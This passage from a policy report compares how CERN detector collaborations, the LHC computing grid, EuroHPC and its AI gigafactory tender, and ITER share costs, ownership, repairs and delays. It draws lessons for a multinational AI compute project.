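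### Who pays for a detector

ATLAS and CMS are the collider's two largest detectors. ATLAS (2007) recorded agreed contributions of 469.4 million Swiss francs, at 1995 prices, from ministries, research councils and other funding agencies.

| Contributor | Total (million francs) | Part for common projects |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.8 | 35.5 |
| CERN | 61.0 | 27.4 |
| France | 52.7 | 22.8 |
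| Italy | 45.0 | 19.8 |
| Germany | 40.0 | 17.5 |
| United Kingdom | 34.0 | 15.0 |
| Japan | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| All others | 123.8 | 55.1 |

Like ITER, ATLAS values parts using an agreed price list, which leaves out some real costs. NA62, a smaller CERN experiment, excludes some of its institutes' work from construction costs and does not monitor that work centrally (NA62 Collaboration, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2011).

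The institutes divided most of the ATLAS detector into small packages. For example, Japan took 57 percent of the silicon sensors for the central part, the United Kingdom 25 percent and Norway 18 percent. Seventeen funding agencies each contributed a million francs or less in total. Dividing the work this way makes the detector less dependent on any one agency, though a missing cable or chip can still delay a much larger assembly.

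Common projects, the parts that the collaboration manages jointly, account for 44 percent of the total. Magnets and their supporting equipment make up about two thirds of that cost, and the rest includes insulated vessels for the cold parts, radiation shielding and general infrastructure. Each of the seven largest contributors put 43 to 45 percent of its contribution into common projects, which suggests that ATLAS had something close to a standard rate. A standard rate makes sense because few universities would volunteer to pay for shielding if they could build a particle tracker instead.

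CERN (2008) defines a common fund as money that funding agencies pay into joint accounts run by the collaboration's management. Agencies can also contribute to a common project in kind. Japan designed and built ATLAS's solenoid, the magnet around its inner detector, as an in-kind contribution.

When ATLAS drew up its plans, it marked some items as "not covered", including three quarters of a 600,000-franc disk store. By the end of 2007, the agreed contributions were 1.4 million francs short of the estimated cost of 470.8 million, a gap of 0.3 percent. More than 40 funding agencies had therefore divided up almost all of an expensive machine without a treaty. These figures are agreed values at old prices, so some parts may have arrived late and some agencies may have overspent.

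### Who owns and repairs the parts

CERN's General Conditions for experiments apply to every detector on its site. The current version, from December 2020, is annexed to CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Detector Research and Development n (DRDn) Collaboration* (2024), a draft template for groups that develop new detectors. An institute that supplies a part keeps ownership of it unless the institute and CERN's research director agree otherwise in writing. If several institutes built something and nobody can work out their shares, they own it jointly.

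Each collaboration must keep an inventory of who owns what. CERN insures a part against fire, explosion, natural disaster and water damage only once the part is on the site and in the inventory. It does not automatically insure parts against crane accidents, although these may be a more likely cause of losing a 10-tonne magnet. If nobody can establish who owns an item, CERN may act as its owner.

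The CMS memorandum divides the cost of running a detector into three categories:

- The whole collaboration shares common costs, normally in cash.
- The institutes responsible for a component pay for its upkeep, and provide spare parts and skilled staff.
- CERN pays for general services from its own budget.

An institute that builds a component takes on years of work. If the component needs major modifications, responsibility passes to the whole collaboration, which protects a small university from a bill it could not afford.

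The collaboration divides common costs among institutes in proportion to the number of scientists with doctorates at each who are entitled to sign its papers. If the yearly bill is 10 million francs and there are 1,000 such scientists, a university with 20 of them pays 200,000 francs, whatever the value of the parts it built. This charges institutes according to how much they use the detector and discourages them from adding inactive scientists to the author list.

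An institute that leaves still owns its equipment but must let the collaboration keep using it for as long as the experiment needs it, unless the collaboration agrees otherwise. Funding agencies that withdraw from CMS must give 18 months' notice and negotiate reasonable compensation. The draft template for new groups shortens the notice to 12 months. It also lets CERN end an institute's participation if the Council restricts cooperation with a particular state, as the Council did with Russia.

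When an experiment ends, each owner must dismantle its parts, remove them and dispose of them safely at its own expense. It may instead give them to a new owner, who can reuse them on the site with CERN's approval. If the owner does nothing after a written warning, CERN can dispose of the parts and charge the owner. Under the 2008 conditions, the collaboration as a whole normally paid the removal costs. Charging each owner is simpler, but 30 years after delivering a part, an institute may have closed or lost its funding and be unable to pay.

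### How far the agreements bind

The memoranda for CMS's operation and for new detector groups state that they are not legally binding, except for a few listed articles in the newer one. Institutes and agencies merely recognize that the experiment depends on everyone keeping to the terms. The General Conditions are binding and prevail over the memoranda if they conflict.

The binding General Conditions oblige each institute to deliver the equipment it "has undertaken to provide", on the agreed timetable and to the agreed specification. The undertaking itself is in a memorandum that asks only for best efforts, but a lawyer could argue that the General Conditions make it binding. The argument would rarely be worth making, because each institute bears its own losses. If a late tracker delayed other universities' work, they could not recover anything from the institute responsible. CERN can claim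 for direct losses if an institute breaks the conditions, but not for lost income or lost access to its installations.

CERN has stricter rules for settling disputes than for meeting deadlines. If talks fail to resolve a dispute within the collaboration or with CERN, any institute involved can refer it to the president of the CERN Council, whose decision is final.

| | ITER component | CERN detector part |
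|---|---|---|
| Owner | ITER Organization, after preliminary acceptance in the American case | Supplying institute |
| Promise to supply | Signed arrangement under a treaty | Memorandum, mostly not binding |
| Repairs | Supplier, for up to two years in the American case | Supplier, while the experiment runs |
| Disputes | Arbitration only by consent | Final ruling by the Council's president |
| Removal at the end | France, with money from members | Supplying institute |

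CERN's system is therefore loose mainly about whether a supplier delivers a part. After delivery, the supplier must maintain the part for longer than an ITER member would, leave it in place and eventually remove it. ITER's system is strict about design and delivery and gives the project clear ownership, but it releases the supplier from most of its duties within a few years.

### Why the loose system works

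People who know CERN usually credit its large cash budget, its permanent staff and the scientific recognition that partners share. The documents partly support all three explanations.

CERN's cash paid for little of the detectors directly. CERN contributed 13 percent of ATLAS, less than the United States did. Its cash mattered more for supporting the detector collaborations, which receive particle beams, floor space, electricity, cooling water, cranes and emergency services from CERN. CERN does not depend on these collaborations for its income. The institutes also pooled a good deal of their own money and equipment for common projects. ITER, by contrast, has to build the equivalent of the accelerator, the laboratory and the detectors at the same time, mostly from contributions in kind.

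CERN's staff are at least as important. Under the General Conditions, CERN employees normally fill two central posts in each experiment, technical coordinator and resources coordinator. CERN also helps institutes buy, move, align and install equipment, so a university can promise sensors without knowing how to lower them down a 100-meter shaft. CERN gives no warranty for this help, but it has done this kind of work since the 1950s.

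Scientific recognition explains why institutes keep their promises, and this is where CERN differs most from ITER. All ITER members receive the results, but the companies that wind its magnets will not do the experiments. At CERN, the physicists who build a tracker expect to spend much of their careers analyzing its data, so its failure would harm their own research. Their colleagues at other institutes would also know whose part had failed. Under the CMS memorandum, participating institutes are entitled to take part in the analysis, and a default "may result in specific action against the defaulter". The memorandum does not name the action, but the possibility of losing access to the data probably deters physicists from defaulting.

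A less familiar explanation is that the funding agencies meet often. CMS's agencies send representatives to a review board that normally meets twice a year, approves the budget and is told who has not paid. Scrutineers check the estimates over the summer. If the board cannot agree on new costs, the old arrangement continues, so a single objector cannot leave the detector without a budget. The arrangements are also easy to extend. In January 2026 CERN was still recording addenda to the memorandum for building CMS, decades after the first institutes had joined.

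These arrangements might not work for partners who distrust one another. Most particle physicists want the same results and publish them openly, and their detectors have almost no commercial or military use, so their governments have had little to gain by breaking an agreement.

### Keeping ownership of chips

States could own the chips they contribute to a shared cluster, just as institutes own their parts of a detector. A government would then not need authority to give away public property, and it would still own its chips on paper if the project failed. It might also find the contribution easier to defend in parliament.

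The rule about leaving equipment behind would be much harder to enforce for AI chips. A section of a detector built for ATLAS is nearly useless anywhere else, so an institute that leaves gives up very little by letting others keep it, but chips can work in almost any suitable data center. Suppose a state owns 10,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 and wants to leave after two years. If the price of equivalent computing has halved, its chips are still worth half of what they cost, and taking them home would interrupt the project's work. A binding agreement should require the state to leave its chips and set a price at which the other members can buy them.

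CMS's rule that suppliers repair their own parts would also be a poor fit for pooled compute. The rule makes sense for an instrument that only its makers understand, but having ten national teams repair identical servers would waste money and give ten groups of outsiders access to the machines. A common fund should pay for technicians, spares, and the network and cooling that no state will be eager to supply. ATLAS's 44 percent shows that even a project with many owners may have to manage much of its equipment jointly.

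An AI project would also need a substitute for scientific recognition, especially if it kept its models secret. It could reserve computing time for researchers from each member state and reduce the allocation of any state whose chips arrived late. The project could make that reduction within days, and it would put pressure on a government through its own scientists, much as CERN's system does.

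## Computing that states already share

Processing the data from CERN's detectors takes far more computing than the laboratory has. Countries that take part in the experiments therefore provide computing time on machines they keep, through the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG). EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, instead buys machines together with states and divides the time according to who paid. In 2026 it began looking for companies to build much larger AI data centers, where governments will buy time without owning any part of the facilities.

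### The grid behind the Large Hadron Collider

By the mid-2020s the grid combined about 1.4 million processor cores and 1.5 exabytes (1.5 million terabytes) of storage at some 170 sites in more than 40 countries. The sites belong to tiers with different duties. CERN, the Tier-0 center, stores the raw data, does the first round of processing and sends out copies. Tier-1 centers are large national facilities that keep a second copy and reprocess the data when physicists improve their software. Tier-2 centers, mostly at universities, simulate collisions and run physicists' analyses.

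A center can serve all the experiments or only some of them. *Resources at Tier-1 and Tier-2 Centres* (Eck, 2005) listed 11 Tier-1 centers. Those in Germany, France, Italy and Britain served all four main experiments, while Brookhaven and Fermilab in the United States served one each. A funding agency can therefore fund the experiments its own physicists work on.

The terms are in a memorandum of understanding whose annexes list the centers, the funding agencies, the minimum service levels and the pledges. The index to WLCG's *Sample MoU* shows that the collaboration updates these annexes separately, so it can add a center without reopening the whole agreement. The most recent update, in June 2026, was to the list of Tier-1 centers. A newcomer's institute or funding agency signs the memorandum, and in *New MoU Preparation* WLCG advises newcomers to discuss their contribution with the experiments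 first. Britain's particle physics research council signed for the United Kingdom in 2006, according to GridPP, the British part of the grid.

Pledging follows a yearly cycle. The experiments estimate how much processing, disk and tape they will need, and a scrutiny group of outside experts checks the estimates. The funding agencies then pledge what their centers will provide, many using their share of an experiment's scientists as a guide. The agencies meet CERN's management in a review board, normally in spring and autumn. Under an early draft of the WLCG memorandum, this board endorses the pledges of CERN and the Tier-1 centers every year. According to WLCG minutes from 2006, a separate board represents the centers and guides the project leader but does not manage the grid from day to day.

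Suppose an experiment asks for 1,000 units of processing, the scrutiny group recommends 900 and the agencies pledge 850. Everyone at the meeting can see that the pledges are 50 units below the recommendation, and the experiment has several months to find another center or plan less work.

Agencies pledge disk and tape in terabytes. They need a separate unit for processing, because one core may do twice the work of another. In 2005 the grid used a general-purpose industry test. By Eck's figures, the four experiments together wanted 60.4 million of its units from Tier-1 centers in their first full year of running. The grid changed to another test in 2009 and in 2023 to a third, HEPScore23, which times samples of the experiments' own software. Its designers scaled it so that a reference machine kept its old score, so existing pledges did not suddenly gain or lose value. A joint AI project would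 need to change its tests as chips and models changed, and could use the same method.

The grid measures delivery through automatic tests of whether each center's services are working and through the center's reports of how much processor time the experiments used and how much storage it provided. A pledge of 10,000 units amounts to 7.2 million unit-hours in a 30-day month. If the experiments used only 6.5 million, the center would have delivered about 90 percent of its pledge by that measure. But the experiments may have sent it too few jobs, so the usage figures can be interpreted only alongside the test results.

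The centers or their parent institutions keep ownership of the machines that supply the pledged capacity. Each center chooses its suppliers, pays for electricity and staff, and decides when to replace a server. It pledges a year's capacity rather than particular machines, so the members never have to agree on how fast a server loses value. The members still share the benefit of cheaper hardware. Funding agencies have for years asked the experiments to plan on roughly flat budgets, so capacity grows mainly because each new purchase buys more computing.

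An agency that misses its pledge pays no fine. Like the memorandum for running the CMS detector, the computing memorandum is not legally binding. The main pressure comes from the review board, where an agency has to explain a shortfall to the others. The experiment copes by running fewer simulations, delaying some work or using spare capacity elsewhere. Processing is fairly easy to replace, and the experiments have often used more of it than agencies pledged because centers let them run jobs on idle machines. Disk space is harder to replace because the data must be stored continuously.

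If a government withdrew its machines from an AI project run on these terms, the other members would have no claim on them.

### Supercomputers that the EU and states buy together

EuroHPC gives its members a firmer claim. The Council of the European Union set out its current structure in a 2021 regulation. The EU promised up to 3.08 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, provided the participating states at least matched it, and private members were to add at least 900 million. The Council added AI factories to EuroHPC's tasks in 2024 and AI gigafactories in January 2026.

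The 2021 rules on ownership depend on the type of machine:

| Machine | Owner | Most the EU pays | EU's access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 50% |
| Mid-range supercomputer | EuroHPC and the host state or states | 35% of purchase and running costs | Up to 35% |
| Industrial supercomputer | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | 35% of purchase cost | Up to 35% |

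For high-end and mid-range machines, the host state or a group of states pays the costs the EU doesn't cover. Finland, for example, shared the LUMI supercomputer with nine other countries. For industrial machines, private partners pay those costs. The EU's share of the computing time must be proportional to its share of the cost. Suppose a high-end machine costs 200 million euros to buy and 100 million to run. If the EU pays 150 million, it gets half the time. The regulation lets the states agree on how to split the other half. If they also divide it by payment, a host that pays 100 million gets a third of the total time, and a neighbor that pays 50 million gets a sixth.

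EuroHPC's arrangement is much simpler than ITER's system of credit because everyone is buying the same thing, so nobody has to decide what a magnet is worth compared with a building. EuroHPC still has to value some in-kind contributions, and it values them at cost, with an independent auditor certifying the figures. ITER's founders chose fixed values partly to avoid that kind of audit. Such audits are easier to accept within the EU, where governments already have to account to one another for shared money.

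EuroHPC chooses a hosting entity, usually a national computing center, to run each machine. Applicants compete on their experience, buildings, security and network connections, and on the machine's total cost over its life. They must also show that their government, or group of governments, will pay its share. EuroHPC signs the hosting agreement before it starts buying the machine, so it knows where the equipment will go. The agreement covers acceptance tests, service levels and liability, and requires certified audits of running costs and access time. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes, whereas the ITER Organization has no comparable court if a member refuses arbitration.

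Under the 2021 text, a state selected to host a high-end or mid-range machine must wait at least five years from its selection before it can compete for another in either class. The rule spreads the machines around Europe, though it may exclude the site with the cheapest electricity.

Public-sector researchers use the EU's share free of charge, as do companies for some publicly funded research. Most of these users must publish their results. Commercial users pay market prices and together can use at most a fifth of the EU's time. EuroHPC's director must give direct access to projects that the EU considers essential in an emergency or for its security and defense. An AI project would need a similar rule, with a clear limit on how much of the other members' work an emergency could displace.

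Five years after a high-end machine passes its acceptance test, EuroHPC may transfer it to the hosting entity, sell it or decommission it. If the host takes the machine, it pays EuroHPC the residual value, calculated by a method in the hosting agreement. EuroHPC and the host split any decommissioning cost equally. Mid-range machines pass to the host once they have fully depreciated, and the host again pays any residual value. Unlike ITER's treaty, these terms cover the price at which a host can buy what the other members helped pay for.

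The regulation also lets a host apply for an upgrade between one and three years after being selected. The upgrade may cost no more than 30 percent of the machine's original price. The EU keeps its share of the original capacity and receives a share of the added capacity in proportion to what it pays. A state that finances newer chips in a shared cluster could be credited in the same way, without a new calculation for the old ones.

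### AI factories

EuroHPC's AI factories combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. There are 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The same announcement lists 12 supercomputers as already deployed, but one of them, Alice Recoque in France, is not expected until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

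EuroHPC JU sought one company to supply, install and maintain a computer at Vienna's technical university (*Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT”*, 2026). That company is therefore responsible for making all the hardware work together, whereas no single supplier has that responsibility at ITER. EuroHPC will own the computer, and a separate operator will run it.

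States can also lend time on machines they already have. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) encourages them to give EuroHPC a "reasonable share" of any uncommitted time on their AI factories and gigafactories, mainly for start-ups and small companies. The regulation's preamble rules out counting this time as a contribution in cash or in kind, so a state that lends it leaves less for its own users and gets no credit. Generous states may still take part, but an AI project that depended on lent time would need to reward it.

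### AI gigafactories

EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has AI capacity equal to about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). A gigafactory must eventually have at least 75,000 H100s or the equivalent in newer chips. Each gigafactory is likely to cost 4 to 5 billion euros or more, far more than EuroHPC has paid for a supercomputer, so private consortia are to build, own and run them.

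The January 2026 regulation let governments either contribute directly to the cost of the computing equipment or guarantee to buy time on it. An earlier EuroHPC JU question-and-answer note would have left that choice to each consortium. Either way, the EU and the member states would have received a share of the capacity over five years. Governments would have paid a direct contribution at the start, while purchase payments would have been spread over the five years and increased to cover the consortium's cost of capital. At 8 percent interest, for example, 100 million euros at the start is worth the same as five year-end payments of about 25 million, or 125 million in total.

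Under the tender EuroHPC published in July 2026, governments only buy computing time. They pay nothing until the data center has passed a technical audit and started operating, so the consortium bears the risk of delays and overruns. But the consortium also has to raise all the money for construction, and after five years the governments will own no part of the machines.

The tender seeks up to seven gigafactories in two sizes:

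| | Medium (4 planned) | Large (3 planned) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, minimum H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU payment per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Second phase, minimum H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU payment per project, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

Participating states must at least match the EU's payments, and the EU may not pay more than 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. The EU has committed about 1 billion euros for the first phase. The other 4 billion depends on its budget from 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on. Even so, bidders must already present a binding plan for the full size.

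The tender does not fix the share of capacity that governments will receive. It depends on the price. A large gigafactory with 40,000 chips has 1.75 billion chip-hours to sell in five years:

40,000 × 24 × 365 × 5 = 1.752 billion

If the EU and the states together pay 400 million euros, they get 11 percent of the equipment's time at 2 euros per chip-hour, or 23 percent at 1 euro. Their payment could thus equal 34 percent of the equipment's cost but buy a much smaller share of its time, because the hourly price also covers the building, electricity, staff, software and profit. By contrast, paying half the total cost of a EuroHPC supercomputer buys half its time.

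Bidders quote two hourly prices for each type of chip, one for a managed platform on which users develop their own models and one for ready-to-use AI services. Both prices apply for the whole contract, which may last six and a half years. If the cost of equivalent computing halves every two years, the market price will be less than a fifth of its starting level after five years of service. Governments should therefore insist on prices well below the initial market price, or take more of their hours in the early years. For chips that arrive in the second phase, the tender caps the price per unit of performance at the original level, which is a weak limit if costs are falling fast.

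#### Pooling the money, but not all of it

The joint procurement agreement is the main agreement of 2026 under which European states buy AI computing together. EuroHPC signs and manages the contracts for all the signatories. Eighteen member states had signed the agreement by the time the AI gigafactories call opened, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

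The states are pooling less than this suggests. According to the earlier EuroHPC note, a state's commitment applies to a site on its own territory. If no consortium wins there, the state owes nothing, although it may still buy computing time elsewhere. If a project has sites in several countries, each host supports its own. Governments are therefore mostly paying for computing at home, for the same reasons ITER's members prefer to pay their own manufacturers. However, they have given up control over the choice of site. Independent experts assess the bids and EuroHPC's board makes the decision, while member states have no role in the evaluation. Such a procedure might have helped in 2003, when Europe and Japan were competing to host ITER.

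A country outside EuroHPC can sign a cooperation agreement with it. Under the 2026 regulation, the agreement will specify whether the country's companies may join a consortium and use the gigafactories. The agreement does not itself entitle the country to a share of the machines.

Most of the capacity will go to commercial customers. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, warns that these may include the large American cloud companies on which the EU wants to depend less. The tender permits this and lets such customers run their own services on their part of the capacity. It also sets up a public body that must approve major changes of ownership or purpose, and the consortium must screen all users, including those of its large customers. These powers would help governments prevent a hostile takeover but would not let them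 redirect the chips to a joint project.

#### Bids in late 2026

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for AI gigafactory bids. In October it moved the date to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, because consortia tend to submit large tenders at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium gigafactories to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large gigafactories remained 3 December.

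In November, Nokia, the telecom operator Telia, the cloud providers Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage company Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid for an AI gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

When the call opened, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for starting operation. Consortia have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open, so the medium gigafactories could miss that date even if construction goes smoothly. If EuroHPC took four months to assess the February bids and sign contracts, the last of them could open in December 2028. That would be almost three years after the Council adopted the regulation, a period longer than half the useful life of a chip.

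### Training one model at several sites

The grid can use 170 scattered sites because one particle collision has no effect on the next. A physicist with a billion recorded collisions can divide them into 10,000 jobs of 100,000 collisions each, send the jobs to dozens of centers and combine the results. The centers do not need to communicate while they work. If one loses power, the grid runs its jobs somewhere else.

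Training a large AI model is different because each step depends on the one before. In a common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different examples. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their results, update their copies and begin the next step. Within each group, the chips split the calculations for its copy and exchange partial results many times per step. An H100 can exchange data with the other chips in its server at up to 900 gigabytes per second. Engineers try to keep this traffic, which is the heaviest, inside one building.

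Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, and a step takes 15 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has about two terabytes of results to send after every step. A link of 100 gigabits per second, which would be respectable for a grid center, needs 160 seconds to carry them:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 100,000,000,000 bits per second = 160 seconds

The chips would be idle more than 90 percent of the time. A link 100 times as fast would cut the wait to 1.6 seconds, and software can shorten it further by sending some results while the chips calculate others. So training across sites is possible with enough optical fiber, and the largest companies do it. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to connect its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

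Researchers have also found ways to use slower links. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges results with the others. With an exchange every 500 steps, the 160-second wait in the example would take up about 2 percent of the time. DiLoCo matched ordinary training in the team's tests on models with up to 400 million parameters. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on servers on three continents. That is good evidence that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but the model in the example has 100 times as many parameters. Copies that train separately for longer can also drift further apart, which may make the final model worse.

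EuroHPC's tender favors concentrating compute at a large site. A gigafactory may have sites in several countries, but one site must eventually have at least 75,000 H100 equivalents. A smaller site can sell time to the EU only if very fast fiber links it to a full-scale one and it does a useful job such as backup or balancing the workload. Governments can ask for their time in one undivided block for very large training runs, but the consortium need only provide this "on a best-efforts basis". A government that wanted to train a large model would need a firmer promise, because small amounts of time scattered through the year would be almost useless.

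Other AI work can be split among sites nearly as well as the grid's. Once a model exists, separate sites can each run a copy to answer users' questions or test its safety. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the successes, also divides fairly well, because distant sites can generate the attempts and send back only the text and scores. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, using volunteers' computers. A state with a few thousand chips at home could therefore contribute useful computing time to a joint project without a very fast link, if each site had enough memory to run the model and could protect its copy of the weights.

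## Late, defective and unpaid contributions

When a center in CERN's computing grid misses its pledge, the experiments run fewer simulations or use another center. ITER's engineers cannot adapt this way because they need all nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, before they can close it. One late or faulty part can delay the whole machine, and several parts have done so.

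### From 2018 to 2035

Construction of ITER began in 2010, and first plasma, a brief initial test of the reactor, was originally planned for 2018. In 2016 the ITER Council moved the date to 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed a third plan, Baseline 2024, under which research starts in 2035. The Council endorsed the overall approach that November, but each member still had to approve it at home.

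| Plan | First operation | Operation with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| Early plans | 2018 | About 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| Baseline 2024 | 2035 | 2039 |

The 17-year slip in first operation overstates the delay because the older plans started with a short test in an incomplete machine, followed by years of installing more parts. Under Baseline 2024, engineers install more of the parts first and go straight to useful experiments. The last column is a better guide because it gives the date when the reactor first uses deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture planned for power plants. That date has slipped by about 12 years in all, including four since 2016.

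### How much of the delay came from sharing the work

ITER's treaty requires an independent review of management every two years. The 2013 review, led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was unusually harsh. It urged the Council to bring in a new Director-General early, cut the number of senior managers, adopt a realistic schedule, and align the interests of the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies. Only the last recommendation addresses a problem that comes mainly from in-kind contributions. Each agency answers to its own government for its budget, so it has reason to resist a design change that helps the project but raises its own costs. The ITER Organization was responsible for the schedule but did not control most of the contracts.

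The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also blames some of the early trouble on poor management and leadership at the ITER Organization, design changes, regulation and shortages of money. It lists the pandemic, late delivery of first-of-a-kind components, problems with materials and fabrication, and poor quality as causes of the delays that led to Baseline 2024.

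Bernard Bigot became Director-General in March 2015. He obtained the reserve fund for design changes and set up a board where he and the heads of the Domestic Agencies could settle disputes. According to the department, the project had an overall cost and schedule baseline shortly after he arrived. Better management achieved a good deal without changing who supplied what, but the project still did not meet its 2016 schedule.

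The vacuum vessel shows why it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the delay. Each sector is more than 14 meters high, weighs 440 tonnes and needs over 1.6 kilometers of welding, with tolerances of a few millimeters. Europe was originally to make seven sectors and South Korea two, but in 2016 South Korea agreed to take over two of Europe's. South Korea delivered its four sectors between 2020 and November 2024. Europe delivered its five between October 2024 and October 2026, finishing about 16 years after its manufacturing effort began.

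Two groups of factories therefore had to learn the same difficult job. A single buyer could have avoided this by choosing one supplier, but it might have chosen the slower one. Because the members had shared the work, they had a second supplier when Europe fell behind. Fusion for Energy's director, Marc Lachaise, says the European makers also learned from South Korea's experience.

The delays also overlapped, so adding up those from each cause would count many months more than once. Faults in the South Korean sectors stopped assembly until 2024, and engineers had to wait until October 2026 for the last European sector. Either problem would have delayed assembly without the other. Meanwhile, the French nuclear regulator was withholding permission for part of the assembly, and the pandemic had disrupted factories and travel.

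Sharing the work probably did the most harm in the early years, when slow decisions and design changes held up many agencies at once. Since about 2020, the difficulty of making the parts seems to have mattered more. A project that bought everything centrally would still have faced that difficulty, for example in welding the vessel.

### Faults in the vessel and its thermal shield

In November 2022 the ITER Organization announced faults in two kinds of component, both supplied by South Korea.

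The first was the thermal shield, a set of silver-coated steel panels made by the Korean company SFA. The panels sit between the warm vessel and the superconducting magnets, which must stay at about −269 °C. Cold helium flows through pipes welded to the panels. In November 2021 a test at ITER revealed a leak in a panel that had arrived the year before, and engineers later found cracks up to 2.2 millimeters deep. Bending and welding had left the pipes under stress, and traces of chlorine near the welds had slowly corroded them. SFA had used the same process on the other panels, so the ITER Organization had to treat about 23 kilometers of pipe as suspect.

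The second fault was in the shape of the first three vessel sectors, which Hyundai Heavy Industries built. The edges where neighboring sectors have to meet deviated from the design, which made it much harder for automated tools to weld the sectors together. The French regulator had raised these deviations in early 2022. The ITER Organization nevertheless lowered the first sector, with its shield panels and two large magnets attached, into the reactor pit that May. It lifted the assembly out again in July 2023.

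Contractors removed metal from the edges of the sectors in some places and built it up by welding in others. The ITER Organization hired the Indian company INOXCVA to replace pipes on the thermal shield. The repairs interrupted sector preparation for nearly two years, according to the ITER Organization. Work resumed in September 2024, and crews lowered the first completed module into the pit in April 2025 and the second in June.

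It is unclear what the repairs cost or whether South Korea paid for any of them. The ITER Organization placed the repair contracts, so it probably had to find at least some of the money first. The United States accepted a two-year duty to repair its instruments. South Korea's terms may differ, but under the same duty it would probably have been responsible for the leaking panel, because the leak appeared soon enough after delivery. Responsibility for the vessel is harder to assign because the ITER Organization went ahead with a sector whose deviations were already known.

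The repair bill was only part of the loss. The ITER Organization spent 189 million euros on staff in 2024. Many employees had other work during the repairs, but a two-year delay still means paying most of them for two more years.

A central buyer could have hired the same two manufacturers and received the same faulty parts, but it would have had its own contracts with them. At ITER, a claim has to go through the Domestic Agency of a member whose cooperation the project needs for many other things, so the project has a good reason not to press the claim too hard.

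The ITER Organization now does more testing before it installs components. It has built a facility that cools magnets to their working temperature outside the reactor, and installed the first coil there in December 2025. These tests take time and money, but far less than removing a failed magnet from a finished reactor would. ITER also plans to weld all nine vessel sectors at the same time, starting in 2027, to control how much the steel distorts.

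### A faster repair at CERN

CERN also had trouble with contributed equipment. On 27 March 2007, engineers were pressure-testing a set of focusing magnets in the collider's tunnel when the supports inside one of them broke. Fermilab had mounted all of these magnets, its own and KEK's, in their insulated housings. During a test, pressure can push harder on one end of a magnet than on the other. Fermilab's engineers had not designed the supports for this force, and several design reviews missed the mistake.

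Every set of focusing magnets had the same weakness. Engineers from the laboratories designed reinforcing rods that they could fit without taking the magnets out of the tunnel. A repaired set passed the same test on 13 July, three and a half months after the failure. CERN canceled a trial run planned for late 2007 because of the magnet problem and other delays.

ITER took about three years and five months to get from the first leak to a repaired module in the pit. Much of the difference from CERN's repair time comes from the faults involved. CERN had to strengthen the supports in a few dozen magnets, while ITER had to reshape 440-tonne steel sectors and replace kilometers of pipe.

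CERN's arrangements probably helped too. Its permanent staff knew the magnets and could work on them directly with the suppliers. Fermilab publicly accepted responsibility, and its physicists were waiting to use the collider, so neither side gained anything by arguing over who should pay for the first weeks of work. An agreement can reproduce some of these conditions by requiring the supplier and the project to start repairs at once and settle the bill later.

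The collider's worst accident, in September 2008, began in work that CERN itself had managed, not in a contribution in kind. A faulty electrical connection between two of the main magnets caused a large helium leak. CERN had to repair or replace 53 magnets and could not restart the collider until November 2009. Buying centrally made it clear who was in charge of the repair, but it did not prevent the fault.

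### Missing money

A member can also fall behind by not paying. For 2017 the United States gave ITER $50 million instead of the planned $105 million, and the Trump administration intended to cut the 2018 contribution from $120 million to $63 million, according to *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017). Bigot went to Washington in December 2017 to warn that the cuts could delay the reactor. Congress then rejected the second cut and appropriated about $122 million for 2018.

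The lower funding for 2017 still led the US project office to lay off 17 subcontractors, leaving 55 employees and 42 subcontractors on site, according to Physics Today's *Scientific panel urges US to stay in ITER*. An ITER spokesman said at the time that the five other members with equal shares were contributing as they should, so the project had one unreliable contributor rather than a general shortage.

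#### The shortfall of 2026

The problem returned in 2026 on a larger scale. The most detailed account is Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from three staff unions that oppose the cuts. The letter is partisan, but it gives dates and describes messages that Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, sent to all staff.

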